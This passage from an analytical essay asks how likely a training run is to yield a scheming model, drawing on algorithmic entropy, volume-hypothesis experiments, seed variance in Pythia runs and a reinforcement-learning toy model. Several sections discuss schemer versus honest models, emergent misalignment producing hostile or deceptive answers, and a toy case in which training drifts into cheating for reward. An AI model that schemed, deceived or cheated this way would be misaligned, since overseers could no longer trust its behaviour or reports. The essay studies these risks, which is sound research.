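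Zurek's quantity depends on what somebody has measured. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use a version by Péter Gács that removes this dependence. They divide phase space into cells in advance, and define the entropy of a state in cell x as

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x)

where π(x) is the cell's Liouville measure. Roughly, the first term is the number of bits needed to name the cell, and the second is the number needed to locate a state within it. If the cells correspond to readings of temperature, pressure and composition, a few thousand bits will name any of them, and nearly all of the entropy is in the second term. This is the ordinary entropy of a gas. If the cells are tiny and equal in size, the second term is the same for all of them, and only the description length matters.

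Ebtekar and Hutter also prove a version of the second law of thermodynamics for individual states. They assume that the probability of moving to another cell depends only on the present cell. Apart from some fixed constants, the probability that the entropy falls by more than 1,000 bits is then below 2^(−1,000). A drop of 1,000 bits is far too small to notice in a macroscopic object.

Their definition doesn't require an ensemble, but it still requires the Liouville measure, which remains in the second term. It also depends on a choice of how finely to divide phase space.

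### From description length to probability

Getting odds from a description length requires a link between the two, which Bédard illustrates with a race between eight horses. The favourite wins with probability 1/2, the next three with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and four outsiders with probability 1/64 each. Someone who reports the winners of many races in binary code could use three bits for every horse. But if her code words are one bit long for the favourite, two, three and four bits for the next three horses, and six bits for each outsider, she averages only two bits per race. In this code, a horse with probability p has a code word of log₂(1/p) bits.

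A code can also define probabilities, with shorter code words for more likely outcomes. If no code word is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, as with Solomonoff's programs, so each value can serve as the probability of its outcome.

The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, extends this link to all programs. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal computer prints x and stops if coin tosses determine its program. Then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

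2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x))

The first inequality holds for the same reason as for Solomonoff's M(x). The second is less obvious, because an object might have no short program but so many long ones that their probabilities add up to something large, say about 2^(−20). However, a machine can run all programs side by side and keep a running total for each object. When an object's total reaches about 2^(−20), the machine assigns it a code word of little more than 20 bits. There are enough code words because the totals for all objects together never exceed 1. The object therefore has a short description, which consists of its code word and the fixed instructions for building the machine. The length of those instructions accounts for the constant c.

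Ebtekar and Hutter use closely related bounds to replace p, the probability of x in an ensemble that other physicists use, with 2^(−K(x)). This changes little when the states come from an ensemble that is easy to describe, because in at least 99.9% of draws K(x) differs from log₂(1/p) by at most about 10 bits plus a constant. The substitution is most useful when no ensemble is available, as with the contents of a computer's memory after a long calculation.

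### Which computer?

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer, though the invariance theorem limits how much the length can differ between any two machines. Ebtekar and Hutter suppose that programs for translating between two machines take up 12 gibibytes in each direction, which is more than any practical translator they know of. This is about 100 billion bits, or less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin in thermodynamic units, which is negligible when calculating heat and work for any macroscopic object.

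A bettor can't ignore such a difference, since even the ten bits in the earlier example changed the prior odds by a factor of about a thousand.

Schack found a way to remove the arbitrary constant from the averages that matter in statistical physics. The method modifies any universal computer so that the average description length exceeds the missing information by less than one bit, while every state that was simple on the original machine stays simple. A computer designed only to give short programs to the states the physicist already considers probable would also make the average program as short as possible, but program length would then reflect the physicist's own probabilities and wouldn't reveal which states are simple in themselves. Schack's method still requires someone to choose the original machine, and some universal computers have no short programs at all.

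In a 2010 paper, whose abstract Bédard includes in a reading list, Markus Müller tried to weight universal computers by how often each would come up if they emulated one another at random. He hoped that unnatural machines would rarely come up because they are hard to emulate. The weights depend on the process settling into stable frequencies, and he proved that no such frequencies exist over the set of all computers. He argues that every other attempt to remove the constants completely must fail too.

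Ebtekar and Hutter hope that physics can at least exclude the strangest machines. A real computer could have a tiny working part that moves along a long tape, and that part would be too small to hide billions of bits of special instructions. They haven't yet made this argument rigorous. Even if they do, the argument seems unlikely to settle a difference of ten bits.

### A run with nothing left out

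The developer's run illustrates both methods. Suppose she knows her recipe, including the data, and its shortest description takes R bits. A random number generator then draws a 32-bit seed. Before she looks at the seed, she lacks 32 bits, so the physical entropy is R + 32. After she reads it, she lacks no bits, but for a typical seed her record has grown to about R + 32 bits, so the total is about the same.

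Now she trains the model on deterministic software. If it has 1.6 billion weights of 16 bits each, the trained weights take up about 26 billion bits on her disk. But the weights and the benchmark score add almost nothing to the length of the shortest description, because a short instruction to run this recipe with this seed reproduces both. The physical entropy is still about R + 32, so by this measure she has learned nothing from the run.

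She has learned whether she won her bet, but K ignores running time, so it treats a result that would be very expensive to compute as if she already had it. The speed prior doesn't help much, because if the run takes 10²⁵ steps, the penalty is only about 83 bits, which is negligible compared with 26 billion.

Complete physical information would determine the outcome, but she still wouldn't know what it is. Even on ordinary software, where the order of additions can vary, a full description of every particle in the data centre would determine that order, at least in classical physics. Given that description, the chance that the model reaches 800 is 0 or 1. Her credence can still reasonably be 1/4, because she is uncertain about what the description logically implies.

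The coding theorem doesn't improve on that 1/4. Suppose one program runs the recipe and correctly reports whether the model reached 800. One extra instruction would make it report the opposite, so the two programs differ in length by only a few bits, and the exact number depends on the machine. The theorem determines probabilities only up to a constant factor, and for a yes-or-no question that factor can be larger than the odds she wants to know. The theorem is much more informative about long strings, where a pattern can shorten the program by millions of bits.

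### A run with something left out

In practice, the developer leaves things out of her description. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, Bédard and Bergeron (2022) divide the description of an object into two parts. The first describes a set that contains the object, and the second gives the object's position in that set. For a typical member of a set with n members, the second part takes about log₂ n bits. If the developer knows the recipe but not the seed, the finished model belongs to a set of at most 2³² models, and picking out a typical one takes up to 32 more bits. To get odds, she has to decide how much weight to give each member of the set.

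Physics can help justify a prior for the seed. Some random number generators get their bits from thermal noise in a circuit, and engineers can test such a device on billions of outputs. Equal weights for the seeds then have the same kind of support as the Liouville measure for a gas. With these weights, the probability of reaching 800 is the seed fraction, θ.

If nearly every seed leads to about the same loss, the seed is an irrelevant detail in Buck and Merchant's sense, and the final loss is like the pressure of a gas. The exact weighting of the seeds then hardly matters. If the seed does affect the outcome, the physics of the generator justifies the seeds' weights but doesn't reveal θ, which depends on the training recipe.

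An outsider who knows only the company and its budget must also consider many possible training recipes, and no law of motion defines a volume for sets of recipes. If he counts recipes as computer files, one whose code includes a million characters of comments comes in vastly more versions than the same recipe without them. Those versions would dominate his count, even though the comments have no effect on the model.

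In principle, someone could avoid counting recipes by taking every microscopic state of the world that fits what she knows, weighting those states by volume and working out the share in which the run reaches 800. That share would be a physical prior for a single case, but nobody could calculate it, and Valentini's doubts about the choice of measure would still apply. It would also depend on what the person knows. It might be somewhere in the middle for the outsider, but it would be very close to 0 or 1 for a developer who has fixed her recipe and seed and uses deterministic software, because engineers build computers so that the random motion of molecules almost never changes a result. The developer would have to train the model to find out which, and if the outcome in question is scheming, she might not be able to tell even from the finished weights.

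## What does the training procedure itself favour?

Equal weights for the seeds don't reveal θ, but they do give every recipe a prior of its own. Each seed fixes a set of starting weights, and any set of weights makes the network compute some function, meaning a rule that assigns an output to every input. So before training starts, the recipe already gives a probability to each function the network could compute. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the link from weights to functions the parameter-function map. If developers draw the starting weights w from a distribution with density ρ(w), the prior probability of a function f is

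P(f) = ∫ ρ(w) dw, taken over all weights w that compute f

P(f) is the share of the starting distribution that belongs to f. Hubinger wanted this kind of count in the dispute over overfitting. The architecture and the starting distribution take the place of a list of possibilities and a programming language, so nobody has to choose either.

### A network with two weights

A simple example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Each weight is drawn from the same bell curve, centred on zero. The input (0, 0) always gives 0, and the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂ determine the other three outputs.

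| Function | Weights that compute it | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Both negative | 1/4 |
| OR (at least one input is 1) | Both positive | 1/4 |
| Copy the first input | w₁ positive, w₂ negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| Copy the second input | w₂ positive, w₁ negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| First input but not the second | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
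| Second input but not the first | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| The ten other functions | None | 0 |

If all sixteen functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1/16. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for networks of this type with n inputs, the number of input patterns that produce a 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, even though there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions.

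Now suppose there are two training examples, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and both should give 1. Only OR and "copy the first input" fit. If we draw networks at random and keep those that fit, OR makes up (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8) = 2/3 of them. This is Bayes' theorem, with each function's share of all randomly drawn networks as its prior.

Training adjusts networks that don't fit the examples, whereas random sampling discards them. Suppose a simple form of gradient descent takes tiny steps, responds only to examples the network still gets wrong, and stops when both are right. An error on the first example raises w₁, and an error on the second raises both weights equally. A network that starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −3 gets the second example wrong, so both weights rise until they just pass 2 and −2, and the network ends up copying the first input. The seed fraction for OR, meaning the share of random starts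 that end in OR, is about 0.57, compared with 0.67 when estimated from the volume of weights that compute it.

### Simple functions take up more room

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion random settings of a larger network, with seven binary inputs and two layers of 40 units between input and output. Some functions came up far more often than others. The frequencies followed a curve which, if it holds for all 3 × 10³⁸ functions, spreads their probabilities over 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were simple in the sense that a compression program could shorten the list of their outputs. They fitted an upper limit of the form

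P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. This resembles Solomonoff's prior, but a and b depend on the network, so an extra bit of complexity need not halve the probability.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias affects what training finds. They used a type of network whose preference for simple functions weakens as the starting weights become more spread out. They trained networks to get 64 of the 128 input patterns right and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the networks with widely spread starting weights did much worse.

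Those networks still favoured simplicity. The simplest functions were an estimated 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex ones were together more probable than the simple ones. The experiment also shows that the prior depends on the training recipe, since changing one technical setting changed it.

### The volume hypothesis

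In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed that networks generalise mainly because good solutions occupy more of the space of weights than bad ones. This is the volume hypothesis, and it has stronger and weaker versions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give the strong version as the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at weights w would then be proportional to

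ρ(w) · e^(−L(w))

where L(w) is the training loss, scaled so that e^(−L) is the likelihood of the data. Two solutions with the same loss could differ in probability only because one takes up more of the starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks.

They find a weaker version more plausible, in which volume decides between separate low-loss regions but not where in a region training ends up. Their weakest version starts from an identity. For two regions A and B with similarly low loss,

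P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

A region's volume is its share of the starting distribution, and its density is how much more often training ends there than a random draw would. The hypothesis is that the volume ratio between two regions matters more than the density ratio. In the two-weight network, the volume ratio of OR to "copy the first input" is 2 and the density ratio is about 0.67, which brings the odds down to 1.35. Volume alone correctly predicts that OR is more common, but it overstates the odds.

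### A million trained networks

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), an early test of the strong version, trained a million small networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary kind, which uses random batches of data.) Each network trained on the same 10,000 images until it labelled them all correctly, then labelled the same 100 new images. The researchers counted how often each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labellings of the new images came up. They then drew a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

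The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these labellings usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Changing the optimiser or batch size made smaller but measurable differences.

About 2.3% of the trained networks produced labellings that never appeared among the Bayesian samples. This matters for estimating the odds of a rare outcome, because an outcome with a seed fraction of 1% could fall entirely within that 2.3% and be missing from the Bayesian samples.

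Later experiments gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew weights at random until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that such networks did worse on new examples than trained ones. Yang and colleagues, who used more data, found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as trained ones or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. They studied networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1. Guessing would have taken too long, so they sent a random walk through the possible settings and kept steering it away from accuracies it had already visited. The amount of steering required shows how many settings have each accuracy. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

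| Training images | Typical network that fits them all | Network trained by gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap shrank in most of their other comparisons as well. This reconciles the earlier experiments fairly well, but volume alone would still have badly underestimated the trained networks at every size they tried. The gap may almost vanish with the 300 billion tokens of a Pythia run, but that is a large extrapolation from 600 images.

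### Measuring the volume around one network

Sampling random language models until one writes English is infeasible, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and estimate the local volume of a neighbourhood around it. (Nora Belrose also co-wrote the essay against counting arguments for scheming.) The neighbourhood contains the weights one can reach from the trained ones in a straight line without changing the network's predictions by more than a small amount. Its local volume is the probability that a random draw from the distribution of starting weights lands inside it.

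To estimate the volume of a region of weights that give similar predictions, researchers move the weights in a random direction and search for the distance r at which the predictions have changed too much. In a plane, the region's area is π times the average of r² over all directions. With n weights, its volume is a constant times the average of rⁿ, adjusted for the distribution of starting weights.

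This is hard because the length in each direction is raised to the power of n, the number of weights. In a network with 30 million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about 10¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as much. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost always misses them. The resulting estimate is very likely to be too small and very unlikely to be much too large. Scherlis and Belrose sample more often in directions that appear flat from the optimiser's records, then correct for the uneven sampling. Because large overestimates are so unlikely, they treat whichever method gives the largest volume as the most accurate.

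For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. The denominator has nearly twelve zeros for each weight. The probability falls smoothly over most of training as the model learns more.

They also compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which they had rewarded for doing badly on a separate set of images, much as Goldstein and colleagues had done. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse. Its local volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, while the poison was mainly slowing it down. After about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images fell well behind, its volume dropped below the normal network's. The difference appeared even when they measured volume using only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

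This fits the volume hypothesis, because the network that ordinary training avoids has a smaller volume. However, a local volume covers only one neighbourhood, while the probability of an outcome depends on all the neighbourhoods with that outcome. The estimate is also far too imprecise for betting, because an error of one part in a million in an exponent of 360 million changes the volume by 360 orders of magnitude.

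### Why gradient descent is not exactly Bayesian

Gradient descent would take far too long to explore the space of weights as the strong version requires. A related method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds suitable noise to every step and in theory samples from the posterior, but Scherlis and Belrose consider the time it would take unrealistic.

Even within a single region, gradient descent can also distribute the weights differently from the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the loss is (w₁² + 4w₂²)/2. With a broad prior, the posterior is twice as wide along w₁ as along w₂. By time t, gradient descent without noise has multiplied w₁ by e^(−t) and w₂ by e^(−4t). If both weights start with the same spread, the ratio of their spreads is e^(3t), which is about 400 at t = 2 and keeps growing.

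Noise from the random batches could correct this if it were equally strong in every direction, but in practice it is stronger in directions where the loss is steeper. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses training with a constant learning rate, in which the weights approach an optimum and then bounce around it. The long-run distribution of the weights can approximate the posterior if developers choose the training settings for that purpose, but they choose them to get a good model instead.

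The optimiser also matters. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that such methods partly undo the unevenness of the map from weights to functions, and so reduce the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume in weight space. This might explain why Adam often trains faster than plain gradient descent but generalises worse.

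### The shape of the loss near a solution

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, explains why some solutions have much more room around them than others. The room around a solution is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², those weights form a disc with area πε. If the loss is only w₁², w₂ has no effect, and the weights form a strip with area 4√ε when w₂ is limited to values between −1 and 1. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the strip's area is about 1,300 times the disc's.

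Making the bowl a hundred times flatter would multiply the area of the disc by 100 at any ε. The strip's advantage keeps growing as ε shrinks. In general, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

and λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. Weights that can vary without affecting the loss lower λ, and for small ε this matters more than how gently the loss curves.

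*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the coefficient for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. It also measured how far the models could be compressed, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger coefficients were generally harder to compress, so the coefficient seems to measure something real about language models at that size. The experiment didn't test whether training favours low coefficients, which would require comparing how often training reaches different solutions.

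### More data can favour smaller regions

A solution with a large volume can still be a poor one. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 60 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A network trained on 60 images labelled about 68% of new digits correctly, and one trained on all 60,000 labelled about 98% correctly. The second network also fits the 60 images, so training on those alone could in principle have found it. But when they measured volume using only the 60 images, the region around the second network was much smaller than the region around the first. Extra data ruled out the large regions, so the small regions around good networks became the largest remaining.

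If the same holds for goals, a model whose training examples fit several goals may end up with the one that takes up the most room, even if its developers wanted a different one. But Fan and colleagues did not study goals, and they say it is unknown whether language models show the same pattern.

Their results on two other tasks fit the hypothesis less well. When they trained networks on arithmetic with remainders and on points arranged in a spiral, training sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than the alternatives. They suggest that many such small regions may together have a large volume. That is possible, but unless someone measures the total, the hypothesis could be compatible with almost any result of this kind.

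### Tests on transformers

On simple tasks, mathematicians can calculate volumes directly for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. One such task is parity, which means determining whether the number of ones in a string is even or odd. Some settings of a transformer's weights compute parity, but training fails to find them. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Changing any single bit changes the parity, but the paper proves that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function whose output is unaffected by such changes for at least some long strings. The weights that compute parity for strings of every length therefore have a total volume of zero. In the paper's experiments, the preference for functions insensitive to single-bit changes persisted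 after training.

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated how fast the share of weights that solve a task perfectly shrinks as the input length n grows. They used transformers with a single layer and adapted the design to the task. They then trained these models on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested them on strings about ten times as long:

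| Task | Share of weights that solve it, in proportion to | Accuracy on long strings |
|---|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | A constant | 100% |
| Report whether ones outnumber zeros | 1 / (n log n) | 83% |
| Report the symbol at a requested position | 1 / n³ | 60% |

The calculation also showed why the last task was so hard. Part of the error in locating a position grew with the square of the position's number. Zhu and Chiang redesigned the model to remove this growth, which improved the share from 1/n³ to 1/n, and accuracy rose to 85%. This result is better evidence than the ranking in the table, because they used the volume to decide what to change. In one exception, a different way of encoding positions made the share for the second task shrink faster, yet accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.5%.

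### Functions are not motives

In all these experiments, a function is a list of outputs on chosen inputs. Mingard and his colleagues used 100 images of digits, and Scherlis and Belrose used 20 stretches of text for Pythia. A schemer and an honest model that gave the same outputs on the chosen inputs would count as one function, and we could not tell from its prior probability how likely each model was. Adding inputs on which the two would act differently, such as a real opportunity to seize power, would separate them, but somebody would first have to know how each would respond.

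Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume might eventually help to detect scheming. Their result with a poisoned network is encouraging, because the network's volume revealed the poisoning on images where its behaviour did not. But they had a normal network to compare it with, and a smaller volume indicates only that a network is more complex. A model might be more complex for many reasons besides scheming.

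Reinforcement learning raises a separate difficulty because it starts from a pretrained model, not random weights. In the two-weight example, 57% of random starts lead to OR, but a run that starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −3 always ends up copying the first input. Likewise, the outcome of the later stages of training depends on how much of the weight space near the pretrained model produces each behaviour.

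*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) begins to extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally. The theory predicts that training will move from simple behaviour with high regret to complex behaviour with low regret, and an agent in a small grid world made this move in distinct steps. If a schemer and an honest model earned the same reward, they would have the same regret, and the theory's comparison between them would depend on the learning coefficient around each. To estimate those coefficients, researchers would first need an example of each kind of model and a way to tell which was which.

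## Do other runs tell us about this one?

The developer can't repeat next week's run, but she can look at runs that resemble it. Researchers have trained small models many times with different seeds, her own team can train smaller versions of the new model, and her company has earlier models of about the same size, trained with other recipes. Choosing which of these runs to rely on is the reference class problem again.

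### One recipe, ten seeds

The fifty Pythia runs cover five model sizes, with ten seeds for each. Van der Wal and colleagues gave the finished models multiple-choice tests and found that models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy, with two exceptions among the ten largest models, which have 410 million weights. Those two runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size and were the only runs in which the training loss suddenly spiked.

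With a flat prior over θ, counting only the ten largest models gives an eleventh run at that size a 3/12 chance, or 25%, of going wrong in the same way. Counting all fifty runs gives 3/52, or about 6%. The lower figure is too low if instability grows with size, but trouble at only one of five sizes can't establish a trend.

On two science tests, the seed had little effect on how many questions a model got right, but quite a large effect on which ones. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models trained with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5 on both tests. If the models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two of them give the same answer about 62% of the time.

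Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the seeds gave to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities p and q:

D(p, q) = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens w. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.33 bits. It is zero if the models agree exactly.

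For roughly the first 16 steps, all the models treat every token as about equally likely. By step 256 their predictions are very similar because they have all learned how common each word is. They then start to use context, each in its own way, and their predictions diverge until about step 2,000, even though every model keeps improving. After that the models slowly become more alike. The larger models do this faster, while the smallest end up about as far apart as they began. On rare words, the models disagree more at the end of training than at the start.

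### Scores with two peaks

Most seeds in the Pythia runs scored close to the average, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found tasks on which hardly any seed did. They took a finished model with half a billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and trained it further on mixtures of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They did 80 runs for each mixture.

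| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU scores of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the runs near zero had not learned to reply with one of the options. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the 10% mixture with a model three times as large, every run learned to reply with an option. The two groups also appeared when they measured the loss on MMLU answers instead of counting right answers, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create the split. But the distribution of training loss, averaged over all the text, had a single smooth peak across the same kind of runs.

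How much this matters for the developer's benchmark depends on what her 1,000 questions have in common. Suppose they all require one skill, which 80% of seeds acquire. Each run will score either 1,000 or 0, so none will come near the average of 800. Now suppose there are 100 unrelated skills with ten questions each, and a run acquires each skill with probability 0.8. The average is again 800, but scores typically differ from it by only about 40 points. A broad benchmark is closer to the second case, unless one shared requirement, such as the answer format, could make a run fail every question.

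Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of motives. They trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. A model can turn "the dog will bark" into "will the dog bark?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The two rules give different results for "the dog that can swim will bark", where only the second produces correct English. All the question examples in training fitted both rules, although other sentences in the data could bias the model towards one of them.

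In one version, 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule. Models with three layers scored around 70% on the sentences that separate the rules, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 seeds scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Larger models followed a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which one. Zhao and colleagues could see this only because they had a list of sentences that separate the two rules, and nobody has such a list for scheming.

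### Why one seed learns and another doesn't

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what changes inside the Pythia models when an ability appears. One task was to continue a repeated list, so the correct number after "1 ... 9 1 ... 8" was 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million weights, though at different points in training.

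In each case the probability of the right answer jumped within a short stretch of training. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Before the jump, the heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token or the token to copy. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the snapshot from just before it and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from just after. This recovered most of the improvement.

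They defined each ability by a single prompt, which makes the result more clear-cut than it would be for a broad skill, but they report the same pattern with several prompts. Ten successes out of ten also leave θ uncertain, since all ten runs would still succeed about 5% of the time if θ were only 0.74.

Still, θ plausibly rises towards 1 for useful abilities as models grow. A useful attention pattern lowers the loss, so training favours it in every run, and larger models learn it sooner. This reasoning doesn't apply to a choice between two motives that lower the loss equally.

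### High and low path dependence

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes two ways training might work. If path dependence is high, the final model depends on what it happened to learn early, so runs of the same recipe can produce very different models. If path dependence is low, almost every training path leads to the same simple solution.

He found some evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers who fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data found that some copies generalised alike and others completely differently. Reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can also succeed or learn almost nothing. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which small networks learning arithmetic may perform poorly for a long time and then all arrive at the exact algorithm. He also cited experiments by Mingard and colleagues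 in which trained networks resembled randomly sampled ones. Overall, he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

If he is right, θ for scheming is close to 0 or 1 under any given recipe, as the forecaster with the U-shaped prior would expect, and the developer is mostly uncertain about which of the two it is close to. If path dependence is high, θ could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

According to the September 2022 post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, early structure tends to survive when path dependence is high, so testers can learn about the finished model by examining it halfway through training. But one laboratory's good result is then weak evidence about another's. When path dependence is low, other runs are good evidence, but a late reorganisation can remove whatever testers found halfway through. The post doesn't assume that the survival of early structure and differences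 between runs always go together, and later experiments suggest that they may not.

Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights of each Pythia snapshot with a few statistics and used them to sort the snapshots into five stages of training. The two bad runs took an unusual route through these stages well before their scores fell. Stages fitted to most of the smaller models also helped identify the bad runs among the largest ones. But the method needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, and it was fitted to only ten runs.

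Abilities gained through reinforcement learning may be easier to predict. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the AlphaRL method can extrapolate the final change in the weights from a short early part of training while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

A model's values can change later in training than its abilities. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving hostile or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of about 40 but did not become significantly misaligned until later. A test at step 8 would have given a good estimate of its final coding ability without revealing how its character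 would change.

A commenter on the 2022 post suggests that path dependence probably varies between training processes, and that developers could treat it as a design choice. A developer who wanted to learn about one run from others could then look for a training process that produces similar outcomes across random seeds.

### How reinforcement learning can lock in a strategy

A toy model from July 2026 by Geodesic, a group that works on AI alignment, shows how runs of one recipe could come to differ. Suppose a model has three strategies for a task. A and B always succeed and earn a reward of 1, while C always fails and earns 0. Each strategy i has a score zᵢ, and the model uses it with probability

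pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning for language models, moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward R fastest. Calculus gives

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − R)

where rᵢ is the strategy's reward. The term in brackets, called the advantage, is the same for A and B. But the score of a strategy also rises in proportion to how often the model uses it. Since log(p_A/p_B) equals z_A − z_B,

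d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = (p_A − p_B)(1 − R)

Here 1 − R is the failure rate, which stays positive as long as the model sometimes uses C. So if A starts out likelier than B, the ratio between them keeps growing, although the reward never favours A. For a model that starts with A at 6% and B at 4%, the equations give:

| Failure rate | Uses A | Uses B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
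| 50% | 35% | 15% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 73% | 17% | 4.4 |
| 1% | 91% | 8% | 12 |

B gains at first, because it too is better than failing, and then loses ground to A. The last row takes about three times as long to reach as all the rest, since learning slows as failures become rare. In the limit A takes over completely, but a real run might stop long before that.

If A and B start out equally likely, these equations keep them equally likely. But real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of answers. Suppose the model gives eight answers, one using A and seven using C. The average reward is 1/8, so A's score rises by 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.11, times the learning rate. B's score doesn't change, because B never came up. With a learning rate of 10, A is now about three times as likely as B to come up in the next round. With another seed, B might have come up first and gained this lead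 instead.

By symmetry, half the seeds would end with B ahead, so θ is ½ for that outcome. With very large groups of answers, each strategy comes up about as often as its probability implies, and luck matters much less. A model that started at 6% for A and 4% for B would then end up favouring A with almost every seed. In this toy model, a technical setting such as the group size can therefore move θ from near 0 or 1 towards the middle.

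Geodesic also applies the equations to motives. A model may do good work out of care for the user or in pursuit of some other goal, and both motives earn the same reward in training. Whichever is more common when reinforcement learning begins comes to dominate. Runs that end with different dominant motives have identical reward curves, and the models behave differently only in situations unlike training. On this account, the odds of scheming depend heavily on the motives a model has after pretraining and early fine-tuning.

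This holds only if the rewards are equal, though. If a schemer sometimes misbehaved during training and lost a little reward, an honest motive that started out weaker could overtake it. Rewards can also favour the bad strategy. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, because some tasks are too hard, while cheating always earns 1. A model that rarely cheats at the start learns to work honestly first, but with enough further training it switches to cheating, so a good starting point only delays the switch.

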